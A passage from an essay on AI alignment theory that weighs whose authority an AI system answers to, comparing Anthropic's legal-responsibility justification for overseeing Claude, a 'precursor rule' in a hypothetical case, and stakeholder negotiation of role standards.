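The companies also wrote the rankings that put them at the top. Anthropic justifies its position by saying that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and it disclaims any special wisdom. By this reasoning, Ada's company has authority over G for as long as the law holds it responsible, and that authority can later pass to someone else. The precursor rule doesn't allow such a transfer, because nobody can gain or lose the power to have prevented something in the past.

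*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also favours roles over preferences, but proposes that everyone with a relevant stake negotiate the standards for each role. Farah might be included in that negotiation, but somebody would first have to decide whose stake is relevant, which is Baum's question of standing.
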